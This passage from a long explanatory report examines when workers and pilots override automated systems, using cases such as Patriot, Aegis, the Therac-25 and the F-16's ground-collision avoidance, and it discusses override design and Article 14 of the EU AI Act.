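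This explanation is plausible, but skill loss cannot be measured from one accident. The pilots also faced so many warnings in quick succession that it was very hard to recognise what was happening, and a well-practised crew might have misread them too. The accident is better evidence that a sudden handover is dangerous than that pilots are reluctant to override, because the autopilot had already disconnected and the crew did not act on a correct stall warning.

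### Patriot and Aegis

Lack of time makes a system's decision harder to check and makes accepting it the easiest choice. If the system acts unless someone cancels, an operator who is still thinking when time runs out has in effect agreed.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two American air defence systems that work in similar ways, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot down threats. Crews can choose how much to automate:

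- In manual operation, they identify each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile.
- In a semi-automatic mode, the system picks out threats, and the crew decides whether to fire.
- In a fully automatic mode, the system fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person halts it.

The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In one, other forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

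Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. Air defence training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and the Patriot missile system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at a misidentified target. The crews could have prevented these launches by withholding approval, but they had learned to react quickly and not to question the system.

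The crews' trust was only one cause. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a series of human and machine failures and criticised Patriot's software, displays and operating rules. Better-trained crews would still have had a display that suited the mission poorly.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact on an Aegis ship, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be malfunctioning, and tells them to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not respond. But if time is short, it tells them to assume the contact is an enemy. A sailor who distrusts the equipment may therefore still fire at a friendly or civilian aircraft.

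In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. Unlike the Patriot crews, who accepted a machine's mistake, the Vincennes crew made their own mistake when the machine was right.

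These cases show that an organisation's training and rules can encourage either error. We can't tell from them which practice is safer, because Patriot crews often face ballistic missiles, which leave less time than aircraft do, and a handful of incidents over 15 years is too few to establish an error rate for either system.

### The Therac-25 and the "proceed" key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The machine's software had several dangerous flaws, but the operators also could have stopped some of the treatments and did not.

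*The Operator Interface*, an account of the controls of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, explains why workers who may override a machine often do not. The Therac-25 could halt in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", she could press P for "proceed" to continue the treatment with the same settings, up to five times before the machine required a reset. Some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the manual did not explain.

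When the machine paused, the patient had usually not received the full dose, so continuing seemed right. It could pause up to 40 times a day. Even 20 pauses a day, over 250 days of use, would add up to 5,000 a year, nearly all of them harmless. Mikey Dickerson, a software engineer writing in Military Times, argues that the operator's confirmation had become meaningless by the time a real malfunction occurred. One operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that she was giving the patient repeated overdoses.

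The pause was a soft stop, a safety measure that the operators overrode by pressing P. They failed to override the treatment itself, which they could have ended by refusing to continue. With many frequent warnings, people learn both to dismiss the warning and to let the machine carry on, and after a few thousand repetitions they do both with little deliberation.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

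Sterz and colleagues propose that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. The operator who restarted the Therac-25 meets some of them but not others:

| Condition | What it requires | The Therac-25 operator |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can do something that reduces the risk | Partly met: she could end the treatment, but could not take back a dose |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the danger and what to do about it | Not met: the messages were cryptic, and the manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible |
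| Self-control | She can choose an action, carry it out and keep her attention on the task | Probably met, although habit had weakened her attention |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Presumably met |

Sterz and colleagues require causal power to be real, which excludes "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. They also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. By this standard, the Therac-25 operator was not responsible for the overdoses, because she could not have known about them.

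The test also helps identify the right remedy. Telling the operator to be more careful would have achieved little, since even a fully alert person could not have told from the word "malfunction" and a number that a patient was in danger. She needed clear messages or an independent measurement of the dose. But the conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, so they cannot settle close cases. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether a nurse knows enough if she can see a patient's risk score but not the reasons for it.

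### Unequal blame

Workers may also obey a system they believe is wrong, because obeying is safer for them. Suppose a nurse is 80% sure that an alert is false. Following a false alert would do 10 units of harm to the patient, and dismissing a true one would do 20. Following it then causes 8 units of harm on average (0.8 × 10), while overriding it causes 4 (0.2 × 20), so she should override. But if her hospital punishes wrong overrides and never wrong obedience, she would be better off obeying even if she were 99% sure the alert was false.

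Even a mild penalty can discourage workers from overriding. EDPS notes that operators may not override because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an operator who has to file a report after every override may let the system's decision stand if she thinks she could not explain her own well. Filing a report is a small burden for a worker who has time and a clear reason, but a hunch is hard to explain in writing, even when it comes from long experience.

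People also tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, according to research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite. This tendency protects a driver who does not intervene when a truck brakes by itself. It does not explain why a nurse follows a sepsis alert, because following the alert requires her to act. She is protected because she can say that she followed the protocol.

Workers can also be blamed for obeying the system. At the Israeli cheese factory, most of the staff asked blamed the operator who had obeyed a false alert. Where this happens, workers may expect blame for any wrong decision, whether they obeyed or overrode the system. That is fairer than blaming them only for overrides, but it may still make them more concerned with protecting themselves than with being right.

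### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people may blame an accident on someone who had little control over the automated system involved. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. Elish based the idea on several well-known accidents and their media coverage.

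The British Post Office scandal fits her description. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The automation bias was at Post Office headquarters, which accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them and even though it was unlikely that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

Experiments give the idea some support. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the human was teamed with an AI system than with another person. This is surprising because earlier research had found that people were quite ready to blame AI.

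But the operator does not always take all the blame. Accident investigators often look for other causes, as Indonesia's did when they listed the 737 MAX's design errors among the causes of the Lion Air crash. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that the software often gets the blame when automated cars crash. The operator may also deserve some of the blame. The Tesla driver who watched a film had ignored several warnings, although US regulators later concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Elish's examples show that operators can be blamed unfairly, but we cannot infer how often this happens from a set of famous accidents.

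Operators feel less responsible when they have no choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions, but for some participants an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, and did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

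People left with one action made better decisions but felt less responsible for a crash than the others. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. An employer could therefore keep workers feeling responsible by leaving them a token choice, which would make a crumple zone harder to notice. Faas, Uth and colleagues warn against this and say the choice has to be meaningful.

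### Can human oversight excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations of the algorithm do not reliably help. He also argues that because the policies assume human oversight works, they make it acceptable to use algorithms that are not good enough.

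Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, at sentencing. Because the court worried about the score's errors and biases, it required judges to use their own discretion and to see a list of warnings about the tool. Green argues that if the court did not trust the score, it should have barred judges from using it until it improved.

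He also argues that oversight lets institutions claim credit and avoid blame. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion" that staff would review. If a decision goes badly, the caseworker who reviewed it is easier to blame than the managers who bought the system.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) supports Green by citing Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination did better when the AI did not outperform people working alone. This matches the retail studies, in which staff improved the software's decisions where it had little sales history. An average across many tasks is also weak evidence about rare disasters, which are often the reason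 for having an override.

Sterz and colleagues answer that operators have caught automated errors in several studies, and that researchers are learning what helps them do this. Green himself cites one case where child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Much of his other evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which the human can't make any better than the algorithm. A cashier who can see that the floor is clean is much better placed to judge whether the system is wrong.

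Green's argument is strongest against using an override as an excuse to install a poor system. It is not a reason to remove the override from a system already in use, and Green does not propose leaving decisions to algorithms. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. An employer could apply the same rule by testing whether its staff catch a system's errors before relying on them to do so.

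### What employers can do

**Protection for good-faith overrides** would remove the penalty that makes obedience safer. Managers would judge an override by what the worker knew at the time, not by how it turned out, and would apply the same standard to a worker who obeyed a false alarm. Direct evidence that this changes workers' behaviour is lacking, so the case for it rests on the research on blame and on accounts such as Beebe's. A written promise may not be enough, since Beebe feared discipline even though UC Davis said its nurses did not normally face it. Even with legal protection, workers would probably need to see colleagues make honest mistakes without being punished.

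**Practice with planted false alarms** has better support. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system. These findings are compatible if people learn more from experiencing an error than from being warned about it. Exercises should also include true alarms that look false, since a worker who sees only false ones learns to dismiss every alarm. Simulators are the safest place for these exercises, because a planted sepsis alert on a real ward could lead a nurse to treat a healthy patient. Airlines also encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain the skills they would need if they had to take over from the automation.

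**Enough staff and time** matter because an operator can't check an alarm while she is doing something else. One promising method is to have people form their own judgement before they see the system's answer. Sterz and colleagues report that this partly reduces the answer's influence, although users accept such systems less readily. The method also takes time that a busy ward may not have. Extra people can help by looking at the problem afresh, as the supervisor reportedly did at Three Mile Island, but the Vincennes case shows that a larger crew can still agree on a mistake. There is little evidence on how many staff are enough, and the number will differ between a control room and a truck cab.

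**Reviewing override records to correct the system** has the best evidence of the four. When Sun and colleagues changed Alibaba's packing algorithm to allow for the ways workers departed from it, workers overrode it less and packed faster. Reviewers should also examine a sample of the alarms that workers obeyed, or they will miss cases where workers were wrong to obey. They should not set a target for the number of overrides, because staff who agree with a good system may simply be right, although some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Workers who expect managers to use the records against them may enter meaningless reasons, like those in the Riyadh hospitals' files.

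Workers also need to learn what happened to their corrections. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before using it, so he updated the assistant with it only once. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating and helped the tutors share ideas, but they remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists also asked for a clear role and a meaningful contribution to the work. An employer could meet part of that need cheaply by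 telling a driver or nurse who reported a false alarm whether anyone had fixed its cause.

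## How should an override be designed?

A worker who is allowed to override a system and does not fear punishment for doing so still needs a control that works. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16 fighters, for example, takes control from the pilot for a few seconds to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. Its designers had to decide how much the pilot could interfere during those seconds, and they changed their decision after testing.

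### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Warnings help only pilots who can respond to them. A pilot who faints in a hard turn is incapacitated for 28 seconds, according to research cited in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025). An F-16 diving at about 900 feet a second, as one did in a test, would lose about 25,000 feet in that time.

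The software continually works out whether the aircraft still has room to recover. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* describes the steps in an open-source version for other aircraft:

1. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre now, given its speed, attitude and weight.
2. It finds the highest ground near that path in a stored terrain map.
3. It adds a safety margin of a couple of hundred feet for errors in the map, the aircraft's position, the predicted path and the timing.
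4. If the path would fall below this margin, the software checks the sensors for faults.
5. If it finds none, it commands the manoeuvre.

The software predicts the escape path rather than the current path, so a pilot can fly straight at a mountain and the aircraft will take over only when he has almost no room left to pull up.

*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of a flight in the test aircraft after trials in 1998, describes how the system takes control and returns it. About five seconds before it takes over, two arrowheads appear on the pilot's display and move towards each other. When they touch, a voice calls "Fly-up!" The aircraft rolls upright at 180 degrees a second and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Once its path is clear of the ground, the voice announces "You got it!" and the pilot is in control again.

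### Why preventing the crash comes last

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, ranked the design criteria in this order:

1. Do no harm: manoeuvre only with reasonable certainty that this will not make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

A safety system may have good reason to put its purpose last, because a violent manoeuvre based on false data can cause the crash the system was supposed to prevent. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that the software does nothing if it cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, because it might pull the aircraft into the ground. MCAS, by contrast, acted on a single faulty reading.

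Avoiding unnecessary interventions also helps to prevent crashes, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering. Suppose a sensitive version would prevent 98% of crashes when switched on, but one pilot in ten switches it off out of annoyance. It then prevents about 88% of crashes overall. A less sensitive version that prevents 95% would be better if everyone left it on.

Designers therefore had to find out when pilots consider an intervention too early. According to Altunkaya and Ozkol, researchers agree that an intervention is not a nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". The aircraft should use the full permitted force and just reach the edge of the safety margin. A gentler recovery would have to start sooner, when the pilot might still be about to pull up without help.

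In the F-16 tests, pilots typically pulled up with about 1.5 seconds to spare. Software that acts later than this interrupts only pilots who have already waited longer than usual. On the demonstration flight, the test pilot flew about 200 feet above the desert at more than 500 knots, rolling upside down to follow the far sides of ridges, and the software made no unwanted recoveries. He was an expert who knew the system well, but few pilots would give it a harder test.

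This approach doesn't transfer directly to trucks. The F-16 carries a map of the ground, which does not move, while a truck's radar has to identify objects that no map shows. Late, forceful intervention spares a pilot needless interruptions, but on a motorway, with cars close behind, it may cause a rear-end collision.

### Why testers removed part of the override

Pilots insisted on final authority, so the testers at first let them override the autopilot at any time with the stick. But the software started the recovery at almost the last moment, so even a slight movement in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum height. In some tests, a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. An aircraft descending at 900 feet a second falls 270 feet in that time even if the pilot only delays the recovery.

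The testers then blocked the pilot's commands to roll (tilt the wings) and yaw (swing the nose sideways) during a recovery. He could still pull up harder, within the limit on angle of attack. He could also end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

Designers can reasonably remove the stick override and keep the paddle switch because a pilot's use of the switch is better evidence that he means to stop the recovery. The system mainly saves pilots who don't know that they are about to crash, and a disoriented pilot may well move the stick the wrong way. His stick movements are therefore poor evidence that the recovery is a mistake. A pilot is unlikely to press the paddle switch by flinching or slumping, so a press usually means that he knows what the aircraft is doing and wants it to stop, though he may still be wrong.

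The switch also prevents the pilot and the autopilot from steering against each other, as a crew and their autopilot did before the Nagoya crash. On the F-16, the pilot can strengthen the recovery or end it, but he cannot weaken it without ending it.

### How well has the system worked?

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and earlier reported 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The totals probably differ because they come from different dates.

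One of those saved was a student pilot who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The aircraft rolled upright and began to pull up, and as he came round he pulled harder. The 1998 testers had deliberately allowed pilots to do this.

These counts don't include any harm the system may have caused or any crashes it failed to prevent. FAA VAIL Project says that no F-16 has had this kind of accident since the system was installed. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation* reports that a disoriented F-16 pilot died in a crash in December 2020 while flying at night, in bad weather and without working GPS. If his aircraft had Auto GCAS, the claim is wrong. The crash might also show a drawback of "do no harm", because software without reliable position data may have to stay inactive. Even so, the saves are impressive, since no warning could have helped an unconscious pilot.

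### What a usable override requires

A system should act only when independent sensors agree. Suppose two sensors each raise a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in only 0.01% of safe cases. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice, the figure rises to about 0.1%. Two vanes on the Lufthansa aircraft froze at the same angle, so designers should combine sensors of different kinds. The F-16, for example, compares its radar height with the stored terrain map.

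Requiring agreement also raises the share of dangers missed from 10% to 19% in this example. That is acceptable for MCAS, which pilots can do without, but more serious for emergency brakes.

Designers should limit how hard and how often a system can intervene, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS. Once an operator has cancelled an intervention, the same reading from the same sensor should not trigger it again, because a repeated reading adds almost no evidence, as with the later missile warnings Petrov received.

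The operator also needs to see what triggered the intervention. The Lufthansa crew got a misleading message, and Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse, got no explanation. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends showing an automated system's interpretation next to other information about the situation, because a system cannot reliably detect its own misunderstanding. Its example is a marathon runner whose resting heart rate is low enough to keep setting off a hospital alarm. A nurse who can see his normal rate next to the current one will recognise the false alarm at once. A truck driver has no time to read an explanation while her brakes are on, so she needs a simple symbol during the event and the details afterwards.

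The operator should be able to stop an automated intervention immediately with one control within reach, without first diagnosing the fault. The F-16 pilot's paddle switch is on the stick he is already holding. The Lufthansa pilots, by contrast, had to work out which switch to use. The control also has to be within reach of whoever needs it, including people outside the vehicle, such as the San Francisco firefighters who had to break a driverless taxi's window.

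After an override, the operator must be able to continue safely. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the cutoff switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric motor that the pilots needed to undo its effects. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) lists 361 requirements for people working with robots, 11 of them about override and shutdown. One is that the operator should be able to take "partial or full manual control". The Ethiopian pilots needed partial control, with the software off and the motor on. Designers should also test whether an override works after the machine has done some damage, as MCAS had by the time the pilots switched it off.

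Protection should resume automatically after an override, because people forget to restore it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes truck drivers who switch off the brake assistant when cars merge closely in front of them and sometimes fail to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and then signals that it is working again. The F-16 test system went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear and became active again when he raised it.

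By contrast, an industrial robot standard quoted by Mavridou and colleagues appears to let a robot resume autonomous operation after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. A robot arm can hit someone if it restarts by itself, whereas leaving a brake assistant off can allow a collision. Even a protective system should stay off while its fault remains, but MCAS turned itself back on.

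Finally, the system should log each intervention and override. An automatic record of the sensor readings and control movements could have given the Lion Air mechanics more information than the crew's incomplete entry in the defect log. The system should also give people a quick way to add information it lacks.

Herrmann suggests using such records to decide when to change the system itself. If drivers suspend automatic braking at every motorway entrance, the software could suppress it there and sound a clear warning instead. But vehicles merge there, so real collisions may also be more likely. Before making the change, a manufacturer should check how many of the suppressed activations would have been correct.

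### Hard stop, soft stop or another person's approval?

The choice depends on how much time there is, whether a mistake can be undone, who would suffer from it and who may have the missing information:

| | Soft stop | Another person's approval | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Works even if the operator has only seconds | The approver must answer before delay does serious harm | Needs no decision at the time |
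| Reversibility | Best if a wrong override can be corrected, or if waiting is worse | Worth considering if a wrong override cannot be undone | Best if the blocked action is almost always irreversible and harmful |
| Risk to others | Best if others face little risk, or would also suffer from delay | Useful if the approver can see a risk to others that the operator cannot | Useful if any exception would endanger others |
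| Missing information | The operator has it | The approver has it, or can check the operator's reasoning | No one could have information that would justify an exception |

When these considerations conflict, it is sensible to consider time first. False braking can cause an irreversible crash, which might justify a second opinion, but nobody can give one in two seconds. Skoog measured the safety of test flights by "available reaction time", the time between the start of a recovery and the moment when starting one would be too late. A similar measure works for overrides. An operator does not really have an override if she needs four seconds to recognise and cancel a false alarm but the harm occurs after three.

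When there is time for approval, its value depends on how often operators are wrong. Let q be the share of attempted overrides that are mistakes, and c the share of those mistakes that the approver catches. Suppose that the approver never refuses a correct override. Requiring approval is better than a soft stop if

q·c·(harm from a wrong override) > (1 − q)·(harm from delaying a correct one)

The left side is the harm that approval prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. At the Riyadh hospitals, reviewers judged 57% of overrides of new drug allergy alerts to be inappropriate, but only 5% for egg allergy alerts. If the approver catches half of the mistakes, approval prevents more harm than it causes when a wrong override is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a delay for new drug allergy alerts, and more than 38 times as harmful for egg allergy alerts. A hospital could therefore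 require a pharmacist's approval to override new drug allergy alerts and let doctors dismiss egg allergy alerts without approval.

The delay can also last much longer than a phone call, as it did for some patients in the Philadelphia trial. Hospitals that require approval need to keep the pending order visible and pass it to someone else if nobody answers.

### A sepsis alert and a braking truck

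The alert about Adam Hart's dialysis patient called for several actions, and each needs a different override rule. Hart could examine the patient within a minute at almost no risk to her, so the hospital can reasonably require an examination after every alert. A blood test carries a small risk, so a nurse should be able to postpone it by giving a reason, such as leukaemia, and telling the doctor.

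A nurse should be able to withhold intravenous fluids without a doctor's approval, but a doctor should promptly decide what to do instead. Hart had seen the dialysis catheter that made fluids risky, while a doctor could choose another treatment. If each hour's delay raises mortality by 4%, and the effect is proportional to the length of the delay, a ten-minute call raises it by about 0.7%. That increase matters if the patient has sepsis, but it is probably worth accepting when the nurse has found a specific reason the fluids could be dangerous.

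The screen should show what triggered the alert and offer "dialysis" as a reason for withholding fluids. If the nurse withholds them, the rest of the sepsis protocol should continue. The software could silence repeats of the alert for a while, but it should alert the nurse again if the patient shows a new sign of deterioration. Staff could later use the log to find out whether the protocol needs an exception for dialysis patients.

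Suppose a Freightliner Cascadia truck approaches an overpass at 90 km/h and its radar mistakes the overpass for a stopped vehicle. The driver can see that the road is clear, but she has about two seconds to act, and a driver behind her may have no more time than that to react. Nobody else could approve an override in time. Emergency braking should therefore be a soft stop, which the driver can override herself, because a hard stop would leave her unable to correct the mistake.

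If only one sensor detects an obstacle, the truck could warn the driver and brake at no more than 0.25 g until another sensor confirms it. After two seconds, the truck would still be travelling at about 72 km/h, compared with 47 km/h under full braking, so the driver behind would have more time to respond.

But gentler braking takes longer to stop the truck when the danger is real. If the truck brakes gently for the first two seconds, it needs about 79 metres to stop instead of 52, so it would have to start braking about a second earlier. The evidence of danger is weaker at that distance, which may mean more false alarms, although each would do less harm. Engineers would have to test whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

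The driver should be able to cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator past a clear point of resistance, even if her foot is already on the pedal. The resistance helps to separate a deliberate override from a twitch, as does the force needed to disengage the F-16's autopilot. She may still press the wrong pedal in panic, so tests should include startled drivers. The override should apply only to that obstacle, so that the truck can still brake automatically for the next one. The truck should save the radar and camera data so that engineers can find out what went wrong.

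### Drones and diesel engines

Some locks have hindered emergency crews. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used to program its drones not to fly in certain zones around airports and other sensitive sites. Even a fire or police service that had the authorities' permission to fly there had to get DJI to unlock the drone. In January 2025, DJI replaced these locks in the US with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It said the old process had delayed public safety agencies doing lifesaving work.

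Under the old arrangement, DJI was the wrong party to give approval, because it was not at the scene and did not decide who could use the airspace. The emergency service might have both permission and an urgent reason to fly. But hobbyists, who may have neither, now also get warnings instead of locks. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that the locks had contributed significantly to aviation safety and that the change could matter most for people who know little about airspace restrictions.

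A collision with an aircraft is irreversible, and the people on board have no say in the drone user's decision. Days before DJI's announcement, a drone hit an aircraft fighting a wildfire in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. DJI could have made a narrower change by unlocking emergency services' drones in advance and keeping the locks for everyone else near runways. This would require DJI to maintain a list of trusted users, and it would still inconvenience commercial pilots with permission to fly. But it would remove the delay for emergency crews without removing the protection for others.

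Diesel engines present a similar problem, but the harm they cause builds up much more slowly. Many modern engines use a fluid to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust and a filter to trap soot. If the fluid runs out or the system detects certain faults, the software may cut engine power to make the owner fix the problem. A fire engine could therefore lose power while responding to a fire.

In 2012, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed its rules so that manufacturers could design ambulances and fire engines to keep their power when there is a problem with the emissions controls. In August 2025, after complaints from farmers and truckers, it issued guidance urging manufacturers to update existing diesel vehicles so that a problem with the exhaust fluid reduces power gradually over a much longer period. The guidance also said that new diesel trucks from model year 2027 should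 be designed to avoid a sudden, severe loss of power.

The exception for emergency vehicles is easy to defend because a few more hours of pollution from one fire engine do little harm, while people could die if it loses power on the way to a fire. The case for exempting ordinary trucks is weaker, because there are many more of them and their owners may put off repairs to save money. People who live near busy roads breathe the extra pollution without a say in it. A gradual loss of power is a reasonable compromise if it still makes owners repair the fault, since the harm from emissions depends mainly on how long the fault lasts.

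### Intervenability

Herrmann uses "intervenability" for a system's ability to support temporary changes by its users. Users can intervene without shutting the machine down or permanently changing its settings. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking until a group of children has passed, after which the car continues by itself. The term also covers decisions about individual cases, such as delaying one warehouse order until a storm is over.

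Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort. Pausing a process is on the lowest level, temporarily changing a threshold is on the third, and managing the effects on several connected processes is on the highest. He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan actions, not from experiments. They are still useful because a driver with two seconds can do little more than cancel, while a maintenance engineer with a day can raise an alarm threshold and see whether a pump really fails.

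Jalaeian and colleagues take a stronger position than the F-16's designers. Two of their fourteen design principles are that technology should interrupt people no more forcefully than necessary and that users must always be able to take full control. They argue that people are responsible for the outcome even while the automation is in control. The F-16 meets the second principle if full control means being able to end the recovery, but not if it means being able to steer throughout. A hard stop that blocks a fatal injection does not meet it at all, but hospitals have good reason to keep that stop.

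Robotics specialists interviewed by Mavridou and colleagues also thought a robot must sometimes guide a person or temporarily take over, especially when there is an error or time is short. Their view fits the F-16 better than a rule that the person always comes first does. But it doesn't justify leaving out the override switch, because the robot may be the one making the error.

None of these proposals has evidence comparable to the F-16's flight tests. Jalaeian and colleagues revised their principles after 21 practitioners tried them, but say the principles still need testing in practice. Herrmann notes that no complete intervention interface exists yet, and that laboratory studies are difficult because the problems are rare and hard to reproduce.

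The F-16 testers faced a similar difficulty, so in some tests they set the minimum altitude thousands of feet above the real ground, where a pilot could "crash" through it and survive. Truck makers could similarly use soft dummy vehicles to startle drivers on a test track, and hospitals could use simulated patients. Such tests would show how long people take to find the override, how often they use it wrongly and whether they can recover afterwards.

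## What do laws and official rules require?

The European Union and the United States both have rules that require human control over some automated systems. Most of these rules give control to a person the company chooses, or give rights to the person a decision affects. Even a well-designed override may therefore be unavailable to the nurse or driver at the scene who needs it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

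The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. The first two paragraphs of Article 14 require makers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

Under the third paragraph, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The maker can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. For example, the maker of a hospital alert could add a button for dismissing it, or instruct hospitals to have a nurse examine each patient before treatment.

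The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, here with examples from a sepsis alert:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that the score is unreliable before the first blood count |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that an alert can make a doubtful diagnosis look certain |
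| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that only about one flagged patient in five has sepsis |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Withhold fluids from a dialysis patient |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Turn off a model that is flagging every patient |

Clause (d) applies "in any particular situation", so an off switch alone would not satisfy it. Clause (e) requires that stopping the machine bring it to a safe state, so a stop button that leaves people in danger is not enough. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots faced this problem when their cutoff switches stopped the software but left the aircraft hard to control.

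Makers must provide these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no time within which an override must work. Because clause (d) lists "disregard, override or reverse" as alternatives, a company could argue that it complies by letting staff reverse a decision the next day. That argument would be weak for a system that can injure someone within seconds, since the oversight has to match the risk, but no court has settled the point.

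The powers also belong only to people "to whom human oversight is assigned". An employer could assign it to the nurse at the bedside or to a manager in another building, because Article 14 does not give preference to the nurse.

Under the fifth paragraph, an organisation that uses a system to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Requiring two people makes sense when a mistake could lead to an innocent person's arrest and there is time to check, but it would be useless for an automatic brake, which has to act immediately.

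### Who has the duty, and for which systems?

Article 14 mainly binds the maker, which the Act calls the provider. Article 26 separately requires the employer, or "deployer", to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance firm's guide, explains. A maker that builds a hospital alert with no way to dismiss it is probably at fault, as is a hospital that forbids its chosen overseer to dismiss an alert when the system allows it.

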